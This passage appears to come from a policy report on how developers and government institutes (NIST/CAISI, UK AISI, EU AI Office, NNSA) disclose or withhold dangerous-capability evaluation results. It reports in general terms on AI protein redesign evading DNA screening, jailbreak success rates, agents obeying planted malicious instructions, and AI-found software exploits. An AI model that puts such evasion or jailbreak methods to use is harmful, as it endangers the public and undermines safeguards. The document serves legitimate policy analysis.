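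The question set has changed too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the full test as having 279 questions and uses only the 107 that need no images. Scores from 2025 and late 2026 can share a test name but come from quite different sets of questions. Readers of a sealed test depend on authors to report such changes.

### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes synthesis as a choke point, where a digital design becomes physical material. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a Microsoft-led team (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether freely available AI design software could rewrite proteins of concern so that screening tools no longer recognised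 them. Thousands of the rewritten versions got through, according to Microsoft's summary of the study. The researchers then developed and deployed patches with partners across the industry, and the paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

Screening companies needed to understand the team's finding in detail, but the accompanying data and code could show someone how to evade screening. The patches made it less dangerous to publish the finding, data and code, but any company that has not updated its software is still exposed. The team therefore published the paper and restricted the most sensitive material.

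The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds that material. As Microsoft describes the arrangement, researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they plan to use the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved applicants sign a usage agreement with confidentiality terms before they receive anything. IBBIS sorts the data and code into tiers by hazard. The arrangement also provides for lifting restrictions later and for transferring the material to another custodian if IBBIS closes.

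No agency would take on this job during the H5N1 dispute. Readers without access still know that the design software was freely available and that makers of screening tools changed their products in response, which they would have had little reason to do if the weakness were imaginary. But these readers can't judge how representative the rewritten proteins were. Even if a sequence evades a screening tool, the protein it encodes may not work.

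Tiered access suits this study because the people who most need the details are a small professional group that a committee can identify. It would work less well if thousands of software maintainers had to act on a finding within weeks.

### Software flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

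Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because nobody had fixed them yet. The post discussed a few repaired flaws in depth and described others only in general terms. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They promised to publish the documents behind the unrepaired examples within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the people responsible for the software.

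Anthropic has since shortened its deadlines for future reports. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps the earlier 90-day deadline for flaws Anthropic reports before 1 January 2027. For flaws reported from that date, Anthropic aims to share details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high in severity and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. It will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days.

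A disclosure deadline stops an unresponsive software maker from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely, but it can also expose users who have no fix. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, so the final share should be higher. But if maintainers continue at this pace, the shorter deadlines will make details of many flaws public before they are patched.

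Outsiders have already caught Anthropic missing its own deadline for disclosing software flaws. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity counted ten findings that were past the 90-day limit and still undisclosed in June 2026, with 168 more due to reach it within a month. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws and has an interest in fuller disclosure, but anyone could check the count against Anthropic's public list. Garrity also complained that the policy's extensions and waiting periods made it hard to tell when a disclosure was late.

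### How a hash can commit an evaluator to a secret report

In an April post, Carlini and colleagues listed 15 cryptographic hashes of unpublished reports and working demonstrations of flaws that they could not yet describe. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the file.

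An evaluator can use this to make a commitment:

1. The evaluator writes the full report and calculates its hash.
2. It publishes the hash and keeps the report secret.
3. When the danger has passed, it publishes the report.
4. Any reader calculates the hash of the published report and compares it with the old one.

If the two hashes match, the report existed in exactly that form when the hash first appeared. The hashes in the April post are 224 bits long, so there are about 3 × 10^67 possible values. An evaluator could try to cheat by preparing two different reports with the same hash and later revealing the more convenient one. The general method for finding such a pair would take about 2^112 attempts, or 5 × 10^33, far more than any computer could make.

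A hash hides a long report well, but not a short and predictable one. If the invented team posted the hash of a file containing only a success rate to the nearest whole per cent, a reader could hash all 101 possibilities and find the match. The team can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and keeping the string secret until the reveal.

Until a report is revealed, readers cannot tell from its hash whether it is true or even whether it contains much. Carlini and colleagues note that the files behind their hashes could be empty. Confirming the date also requires an independent record, such as an archived copy of the page. In Anthropic's ledger, the "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash or first listed it.

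An evaluator could also commit to many contradictory reports and reveal only the ones that turned out well. Making every commitment public and permanent guards against this. The ledger had 7,349 entries by November. Under the rules in Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company never removes a hash, and marks withdrawn and duplicate entries instead. But if it withdraws an entry before revealing it, readers see only the hash, the date and the new status, and can't tell what the finding was.

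The same method could help with biological tests. One STREAM criterion gives full credit to developers who say whether they preregistered, publicly or with a credible third party, what results would change their conclusion. A team that considered its danger thresholds too sensitive to publish could post a hash of them before the test, which would stop it from changing them afterwards. The hash would be useful only if the team later published the thresholds or showed them to someone who could check that they matched it.

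### Whether vetted replication can replace public replication

Critics object that an evaluator that withholds its methods can make an alarming claim that nobody can refute. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the cybersecurity section of the model's 244-page system card gave no count or list of unknown flaws and no false-positive rate. A company may gain from alarm, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Project Glasswing's partners could more easily check such claims, but Anthropic at first required them to keep findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic relaxed this requirement in May.

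Secrecy for safety is only one reason outsiders may be unable to check a developer's results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because these depended on internal software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. It found similar practices across the industry.

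The usual reply is that science needs competent people to repeat the work, but they don't have to do it in public. A few vetted teams with the full method could catch mistakes that readers of a redacted report would miss. This is a good reply if the teams can choose their own checks and publish their disagreements. It also requires more than the attestation that STREAM accepts, because reading a method and finding it reasonable provides much weaker evidence than rerunning the test.

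Nobody appears to have published a count of vetted replications of dangerous-capability results. The largest documented example comes from the Mythos programme. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the flaws that Anthropic's models reported, reproducing each issue, and had confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). Anthropic engaged the firms, and the confirmed total includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix. The 629 patches are better evidence because they came from the software's own maintainers. Together, the reviews and patches make it hard to argue that the April claims were empty, although they support the claim about finding flaws better than the claim about exploiting them.

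Claims about software are easy to check, because a reviewer can run a demonstration and see whether the program crashes. In biology, someone who holds the test questions can check a result by running the test again. SecureBio did this with o3 and o1, and its retest reversed the impression that the newer model was no better. It has also run its tests on an unreleased model and published the scores. But these tests are benchmarks, and replicating the invented study would take far more work, because a second team would have to recruit novices and run a laboratory for eight weeks.

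Limited access also hinders replication. Charnock and colleagues point out that replication requires stable access to the same version of a model, even after the developer has replaced it. They note that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have promised little about access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% for third-party replication because the company committed to working with outside evaluators only when it judged that deeper testing was warranted, and made no general commitment to have its tests repeated.

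## Routine clearance in government institutes

Even after government evaluators have decided what is safe to publish, they still need their employer's permission. Most of the checks at this stage concern quality and the institute's policies rather than danger. The American system is easier to describe than the British one because CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency with written rules for its staff's papers.

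### A manuscript's route through NIST

Suppose the invented uplift team works at NIST and has written a paper for a journal. NIST requires approval through its Editorial Review Board (ERB) before the team submits the manuscript to any publisher. The process runs as follows:

1. The team enters the manuscript in NIST's internal publications system, where authors, managers and reviewers can see who is reading it and how far it has got.
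2. Typically five people read it: the authors' group leader, two technical reviewers, the division chief and a member of the board, known as the ERB sponsor.
3. The chair of the board makes a quick final check and approves the paper for release.
4. The team submits the paper to the journal, which then runs its own peer review.

The rule applies to any paper with a NIST author, so it binds co-authors who work elsewhere. A university virologist who helped to write up the study could not send it to a journal before NIST approved it, even if the university did not require its own review. NIST leaves it to its staff to warn their collaborators about this. The publications system is behind the agency's firewall, so outside co-authors have to ask the NIST author why a paper is delayed.

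The readers check that the paper is clear, complete and unbiased, that the data support the conclusions and that the figures are correct and necessary. NIST also requires an uncertainty for every measurement. If 24 of 40 novices succeeded with the model, the team would have to report the 60% success rate with something like a standard uncertainty of 8 percentage points, the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 40. STREAM recommends that AI developers report much the same information, but NIST makes it a condition of release.

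NIST's rule on commercial products fits AI testing badly. The agency evaluates such products only under a formal agreement, and it tells authors to avoid product names where possible. An older NIST policy page, which the agency no longer updates, was stricter. Staff could report the results of contract testing only to the contractor, unless the agreement or NIST's lawyers allowed more. Tables and graphs had to use coded names such as "film A" and "film B", and authors could not print the key if it might lead readers to rank the products. In AI governance, people often need the ranking, and a regulator who reads that "model B" helped novices cannot do much without knowing which model it is.

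None of the criteria NIST lists for this review concerns information hazards. A reviewer could object to a dangerous passage, but the list would not prompt them to look for one.

NIST staff need approval before submitting a paper, so the agency can veto publication. NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024), an order that covers political appointees as well as scientists, limits how managers may use this veto. It requires timely clearance and forbids "censorship, unreasonable delay, and suppression" of objective data and results. The order does not override classification, and it lets agency leaders set research priorities. Scientists also need prior approval for official statements that could be read as judgments on government policy. A team could therefore report that a model helped novices, but would need permission to add that the government's rules for such models were too weak.

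### Complaints about delay, and the new policy

NIST surveyed its staff in May 2023, before it changed the clearance policy. Andrews and Zwolak (2024), in *NIST Scientific Integrity Program*, report that about 60% of the 406 respondents considered clearance transparent, and a similar share considered the ERB consistent. But only 27% agreed they could predict how long a paper would take to clear, and 38% disagreed. Some respondents wrote that the process was too slow, that it added almost nothing to papers on basic research, and that reviewers' availability counted for more than their expertise.

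More than 85% of respondents agreed that scientists could work without fear of coercion to alter data or results. Only 11% of federal employees and under 1% of associates (guest researchers and others who are not federal staff) responded, and people with strong views may have been more likely to respond. The figures are therefore better evidence that delay was a common complaint than of how common it was.

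During the 2024 fiscal year, NIST moved the clearance programme to its Research Protections Office, which also handles export controls and scientific integrity. The office reviewed the programme to improve efficiency, clarity and compliance, and scheduled an updated version for fiscal 2025. In their next annual report, Andrews and Zwolak (2024) expected the update to ease some of the concerns from the survey. They also recorded two allegations that undue influence had delayed approvals, but NIST concluded that it had not. Still, authors who can't predict how long clearance should take will find it hard to tell an ordinary delay from an attempt to suppress a paper.

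The ERB approved the March 2024 annual report, but the December report lists the Scientific Integrity Officer as its approver. That officer was Andrews, the report's first author. An administrative report of this kind has little consequence, but the ERB may not have approved everything else NIST publishes either.

In 2025 NIST designed a survey to measure how well staff understand its new publication review policy and what they think of it. The survey asks about their experience of the old policy, the purpose of the policy, the main changes and the specific changes to the review process (Fung, Hall and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Impact of Changes to the Internal Publication Review Policy*). It could show that staff think clearance is faster, but the dates in the publications system would be better evidence of whether it is.

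### CAISI's reports on DeepSeek

CAISI published detailed results under NIST's name before June 2026, mostly about Chinese models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and federal agencies. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on that model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task.

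An outsider could learn a lot from this, including which product was weak and by how much. But the choice of subject was political. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and the announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". American models appear as the standard of comparison. The published record is therefore a poor guide to what CAISI knew about American models, though the political choice of subject does not make the scores wrong, and outsiders can repeat the public parts of the test.

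In December, CAISI (2025) released a further evaluation, which measured how often models agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. CAISI had added questions since September and warned readers not to compare the new scores directly with the old ones.

The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 1 May 2026, explains its method more fully. CAISI borrowed a technique from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

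p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means about ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 roughly 14 times the odds, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models released only two months earlier. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. These are good reasons to prefer CAISI's estimate.

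Readers can check only part of CAISI's analysis. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, they scored 44% and 78%. The gap may be wider there because developers could not train on the test. The gap was also wide on cybersecurity challenges from a university platform (32% against 71%), although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks. Readers would need results on individual tasks for all 35 models in the analysis to recalculate the overall abilities, but the report gives only average scores, and only for four models.

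Anyone can download and run DeepSeek's models, so CAISI needed no agreement with the company.

It is unclear how these reports fit NIST's publication rules. They rank commercial products by name, and the announcements mention neither the ERB nor a formal agreement with DeepSeek. The ERB's rule may not cover them, because it applies to manuscripts intended for a publisher and CAISI posted these reports on NIST's website. The president's plan may also have justified an exception. Either way, readers can't tell whether a CAISI report has been through the five-person review.

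The amount of detail CAISI gives about its private tests also varies with the subject. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) says its private set of malicious cyber requests has 30 items, lists the activities they cover and explains how CAISI chose the jailbreaks. For the biology set, it says little more than that the queries are sensitive and that the test measures compliance and detail, not accuracy. The assessment is dated 8 July, a month after the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing capability reports (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

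### UK AISI's publication policy

The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, said in February 2024 that it keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. It aims to publish a selection of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information.

The institute does not define manipulation, but the obvious worry is that developers would train their models on the tests. This risk is a poor reason to withhold basic facts such as the number of questions. "Proprietary" and "national security" have fairly clear meanings, but "sensitive" could cover anything from a dangerous laboratory method to a result that would merely embarrass someone.

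The statement also leaves out most of what NIST's rules specify. It does not name the people who decide, set a deadline or forbid managers to suppress a result. AISI may have internal rules on all of this, but "We aim to publish" is a weak commitment, and an outsider who thought AISI was withholding a finding could not point to a public promise it had broken.

In 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said only that its methods were confidential. Its later *Our Research Agenda* goes further, stating that AISI cannot publish the full scope of its methods or its research objectives because the work is sensitive. The agenda describes a suite of more than 80 automated cyber evaluations in general terms but gives no details of the work on "dual-use science", AISI's term for scientific abilities that could also help someone cause harm. AISI presents the agenda as a snapshot of research priorities,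 and it sets no new rule for publishing results, so it adds to the 2024 policy without replacing it.

### What outsiders could learn from UK AISI's reports

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first technical results in May 2024. Its *Fourth progress report* announced tests of publicly available models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. The results covered five models, identified only by colour. They showed that even basic jailbreaks worked on the models' safeguards, which was useful to a legislator deciding whether to trust such safeguards in general. They were much less useful to a company choosing a model or a regulator wanting to know which developer to contact.

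AISI probably identified the five models by colour instead of name to protect its relations with the developers, whose cooperation it needed to test unreleased models. Public danger was probably not the reason, since all five models were already on the market and an attacker could have tried the same basic jailbreaks on each of them. At the same time, AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Outsiders could use it to run their own tests on models they could identify, although they could not repeat AISI's private tests.

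In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. Each report named the model tested and set its results beside those of other named models, in areas that included biology and cybersecurity. Outsiders could therefore compare the government's results with the developer's own. Both institutes had tested the models before release, but the reports came out afterwards, too late to inform public debate about whether the models should be released.

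The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) pools two years of research on more than 30 systems and states that it is not meant to compare particular models or developers. It withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, but it does publish overall results. It reports that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. On AISI's private biology questions, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%, and the best models scored up to 60% higher than that, or about 61%.

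Trends like these are good evidence for people planning budgets or laws, and pooling the data makes one odd result less likely to mislead them. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the government published the report to improve transparency and public understanding and to build trust. But pooling also hides important differences between models. The institute found that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other, and a hospital or bank would want to know which was which. The charts plot results by model release date, so a knowledgeable reader might guess some of the names. Withholding the names therefore protects the companies poorly and still leaves readers unsure.

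In 2026 AISI again published reports on named models. Readers can connect these results to a product and check them against the developer's system card, but they can't check AISI's private tests. Since 2024 AISI has chosen the level of detail for each publication, as its policy allows, with no steady trend towards openness or secrecy.

### Freedom-of-information requests

People can request information that an institute has not published under freedom-of-information law. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so DSIT answers requests about it under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Requests about CAISI fall under the US Freedom of Information Act. Both laws give a general right of access, with listed exemptions.

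| Reason for refusing | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Section 24, where secrecy is needed to safeguard it; section 23, for information from or about the security and intelligence agencies | Exemption 1, for properly classified information |
| Commercial interests | Section 43, for trade secrets and for disclosures likely to harm anyone's commercial interests | Exemption 4, for trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government |
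| A duty of confidence | Section 41, where the supplier could sue over the disclosure | Mainly Exemption 4 |
| Internal advice | Sections 35 and 36 | Exemption 5 |

In Britain, sections 24 and 43 are subject to a public-interest test, so DSIT must release the information unless the case for secrecy outweighs the case for disclosure. Section 23 has no such test. This matters for AISI because it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Any file that came from the centre is therefore exempt.

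If the invented uplift team worked at AISI, DSIT could probably use section 24 to withhold the team's transcripts, and section 41 or 43 to withhold the developer's technical details. The headline result would be harder to withhold, because it is far less hazardous and the public interest in it is strong. DSIT could still argue that releasing the result would hurt the developer's sales, because section 43 covers harm to any company, even if the information did not come from that company.

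American law is narrower on this point. Exemption 4 covers information the government obtained from someone else, so it fits a company's documents better than a score CAISI measured itself. Exemption 1 applies only to classified information. An unclassified result from CAISI's own tests should therefore be relatively easy to obtain, unless it is part of internal deliberations or reveals something the company supplied. In practice, a request can take a long time and still fail. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents about its voluntary AI testing framework even after a nonprofit sued and the two reached an agreement.

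A British requester who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for this law. The ICO has ruled on DSIT's use of both main exemptions. In ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), DSIT had cited national security in response to a request for information connected with the 2024 general election. The ICO did not uphold the complaint, but DSIT released one part of the withheld information during the investigation.

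The commercial case concerned ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment. DSIT released some information and withheld the rest, partly to protect commercial interests. In *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), the ICO found that the department was entitled to do this. Both cases show that DSIT can defend these exemptions successfully, but neither was about AI testing, so they don't show how the ICO would treat a request for evaluation results.

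At least one request did concern AISI. In September 2024 somebody asked how the institute had chosen the guests for an invitation-only conference in San Francisco and how much public money it would spend on them. DSIT's *Response* (2024), issued a week later, disclosed part of the information. Questions about an event's budget raise few of the difficulties that a request for test results would.

### The EU AI Office's duty of secrecy

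Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code, the conduct of investigations, public and national security, and classified information. This includes the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

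The confidentiality duty balances the Commission's power to demand access. A company that cannot refuse evaluators has more reason to want a legal guarantee of confidentiality than one that admits them voluntarily. Article 78 protects the information the AI Office obtains but does not stop the office from publishing its own conclusions. If the hypothetical team worked there, it could report that novices did better with the model, as long as it did not reveal how the developer had built the model.

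## Classified testing and the 2026 halt on US publication

The routine checks at NIST and UK AISI apply to work that anyone may read once a manager approves it. Releasing classified work without authority can be a crime. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tests. Some of the material the US government now withholds is secret by law, and officials have chosen not to release the rest. Outsiders often can't tell which is which.

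### Who may classify a test result

The main US rules on classification are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009. Only an "original classification authority" may classify new information. These authorities are the president, the vice president, officials the president designates, and people to whom those officials delegate the power in writing. Ordinary evaluators and AI companies cannot classify a result.

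The official must be satisfied of four things:

- The US government owns, produced or controls the information.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, which include weapons of mass destruction, intelligence methods and scientific matters related to national security.
- Its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to damage national security.
- The official can identify or describe that damage.

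The expected damage determines the level: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. They should leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt that it needs to be secret.

The first condition protects private research. If the hypothetical uplift team works for a nonprofit, using its own money and a model the developer lent it, the government normally cannot classify the result, however alarming, but it can if CAISI runs or funds the study.

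Most classified documents get their markings from earlier ones. If a government team designs a test around a Secret assessment of what a particular terrorist group can do, it must mark as Secret any passage in its report that reveals the assessment. The success rates might be unclassified while the reason for choosing the task is Secret. Facts that are harmless on their own can also become classified when a report combines them, for example in a table that matches each test question to a gap in the group's knowledge.

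An evaluator who thinks a new result needs classification but lacks the authority to classify it must protect the result and send it to an agency that has that authority. The agency then has 30 days to decide. The official who classifies the result also sets a declassification date, ordinarily within ten years. AI developers replace their models much faster than that, so the result may have only historical interest by the time the public sees it.

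### What a cleared tester may pass on

To receive classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed secrecy agreement with the government and a need to know. A tester can therefore discuss a classified finding with a developer's employee only if that employee meets all three conditions, and only in an approved place. The employee cannot repeat it to uncleared colleagues, who may include the engineers responsible for the safeguards.

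Agencies can work around this in several ways. They can clear more of the company's staff, which takes time. They can write a less detailed version for people with a lower clearance or none. Intelligence agencies call this a tear line because the shareable text traditionally sat below a line where a reader could tear the page. Agencies can also tell the company what to do without telling it why. For example, an agency might ask a developer to block a certain kind of question without revealing which answer worried the testers. The developer could do so, but it couldn't judge whether a narrower fix would be enough.

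The tester may tell the public only what the government has cleared for release. Leaked information stays classified even after a newspaper prints it. If a minister or company executive exaggerates a secret result, the tester can't correct them in public. The tester can challenge the classification inside the agency, and the order forbids retaliation for doing so. Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees can also hear some complaints in secret.

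### How a restricted annex works

A restricted annex lets an agency publish part of a report without declassifying the rest. A US agency would typically produce one as follows:

1. The authors mark each paragraph with its classification level.
2. They move the secret paragraphs into a separate document and rewrite the main text so that it makes sense alone.
3. A reviewer checks that the main text does not reveal anything in the annex, including by combination.
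4. The agency publishes the main text and sends the annex to cleared readers, such as congressional committees.

American laws that require reports to Congress often specify a public text with a classified annex. President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI had the same format.

A government version of the invented study could report the headline result, the comparison group's result and the number of participants in its main text. A classified annex would contain the intelligence behind the choice of task and perhaps the breakdown by step. A legislator without a clearance would still learn that the model helped novices.

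A classified annex works less well when the public conclusion depends on secret evidence. If the main text calls the risk "moderate" because of something in the annex, most readers have to trust that rating without checking it. Readers with clearance can check it, but if they find a mistake, they may be unable to describe it publicly.

### Nuclear weapons information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created a separate category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. Restricted Data is secret from its creation, which lawyers call "born secret", without an official having to classify it. It does not become public after a fixed number of years. The category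 can also cover data the government does not own, such as the calculations of a physicist working at home.

Courts have hardly tested whether the law can stop private citizens from publishing their own deductions. In 1979 the government persuaded a district judge to block the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had pieced together largely from public sources. Other publications then printed similar material, the government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article. No appeals court ruled on the question.

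The law makes it difficult for AI companies to test their own models for nuclear risk. A company can hire virologists to write questions and an answer key, as SecureBio did for its virology test. If it did the same for nuclear weapon design, the correct answers might be Restricted Data, which uncleared staff are not allowed to hold. A correct answer from the model could also be Restricted Data. A company therefore has good reason to leave these tests to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

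Starting in 2024, Anthropic gave NNSA a version of Claude to test in a classified environment. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it does not publish the results, and that NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance. The government therefore knows more than Anthropic does about how Claude performed on these tests.

The partnership's more useful product was a classifier that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology. Anthropic described it in August 2025 in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. NNSA supplied a list of signs that distinguish these conversations from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Anthropic told *Wired* that the list was controlled but not classified, so its ordinary engineers could work with it. They built the classifier from the list and tested it on invented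 prompts, because the company did not want to hand over users' conversations. It caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96%.

| Material | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Results of the classified tests | NNSA; Anthropic gets only a high-level version |
| The list of warning signs | NNSA and Anthropic, which could share the approach with other developers |
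| The classifier's accuracy and a general account of how Anthropic built it | Everyone |

The accuracy figures are encouraging but come from a small test. If it included 150 harmless prompts, for example, a filter that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them (0.98^150 ≈ 0.05). The public also does not know whether any version of Claude could help someone design a weapon. Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, objected in *Wired* that if the model had never seen sensitive nuclear data, a failure to extract any would be little evidence of how good the tests were. Anthropic and NNSA cannot easily answer this in public because they would have to describe the tests.

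Still, this arrangement shows that an agency can keep its reasons secret while giving a company information its uncleared engineers can use. It depended on someone at NNSA writing an unclassified list.

### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

CAISI's testing also began to include classified work. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, released on 5 May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover tests before and after a model's release and allow testing in classified environments. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none, and experts from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

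The number published is far smaller. The table lists the items CAISI and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, have published about particular models.

| Date | Model | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with UK AISI) | United States |
| December 2024 | o1 (with UK AISI) | United States |
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | China |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China |
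| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | China |
| Between August and October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | China |

CAISI had published five of these reports by 5 May 2026, at most one for every eight evaluations. The comparison is rough, because NIST has not defined what counts as an evaluation and the first DeepSeek report covered three models. Counting models instead of reports gives seven, or at most 17.5% of the evaluations.

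CAISI published its last report devoted to an American model in December 2024, a year and a half before the reported halt. Since then, its public reports have included American models only as comparisons. CAISI kept testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models throughout, but shared its findings mainly with the companies and other parts of the government. The White House therefore did not end a steady flow of public reports on those models.

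### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that put other agencies in charge of one kind of testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to do two things. The NSA, part of the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War), specialises in electronic intelligence.

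The agencies had to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, including a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting several other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

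This part of the order mentions NIST, CAISI's parent, only as an agency to consult through the Commerce Secretary, and does not name CAISI. The order does not direct CAISI to stop testing or publishing. The classified process covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not apply to a CAISI test of how well a model answers virology questions.

The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not define that phrase or mention public release. It requires confidentiality and nondisclosure protections when a company hands over a model, so even an unclassified result could be hard to publish if it revealed something the company had supplied.

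### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. The evidence for this is second-hand. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the *Journal*'s account, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House, not the Commerce Department. The *Journal* expected CAISI to continue testing models and sharing results inside the government.

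The sources linked the decision to concern that advanced models, including Claude Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. They also described a struggle over who should review models. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the *Journal* called the order a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and for Cairncross. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but did not confirm or explain the instruction.

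CAISI continued to publish assessments of Chinese models. On 8 July it judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be similar to GPT-5.2 in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed two weeks later. It came out early enough to warn defenders, a week after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and four days before the planned release of its weights, the files that let anyone run and modify the model.

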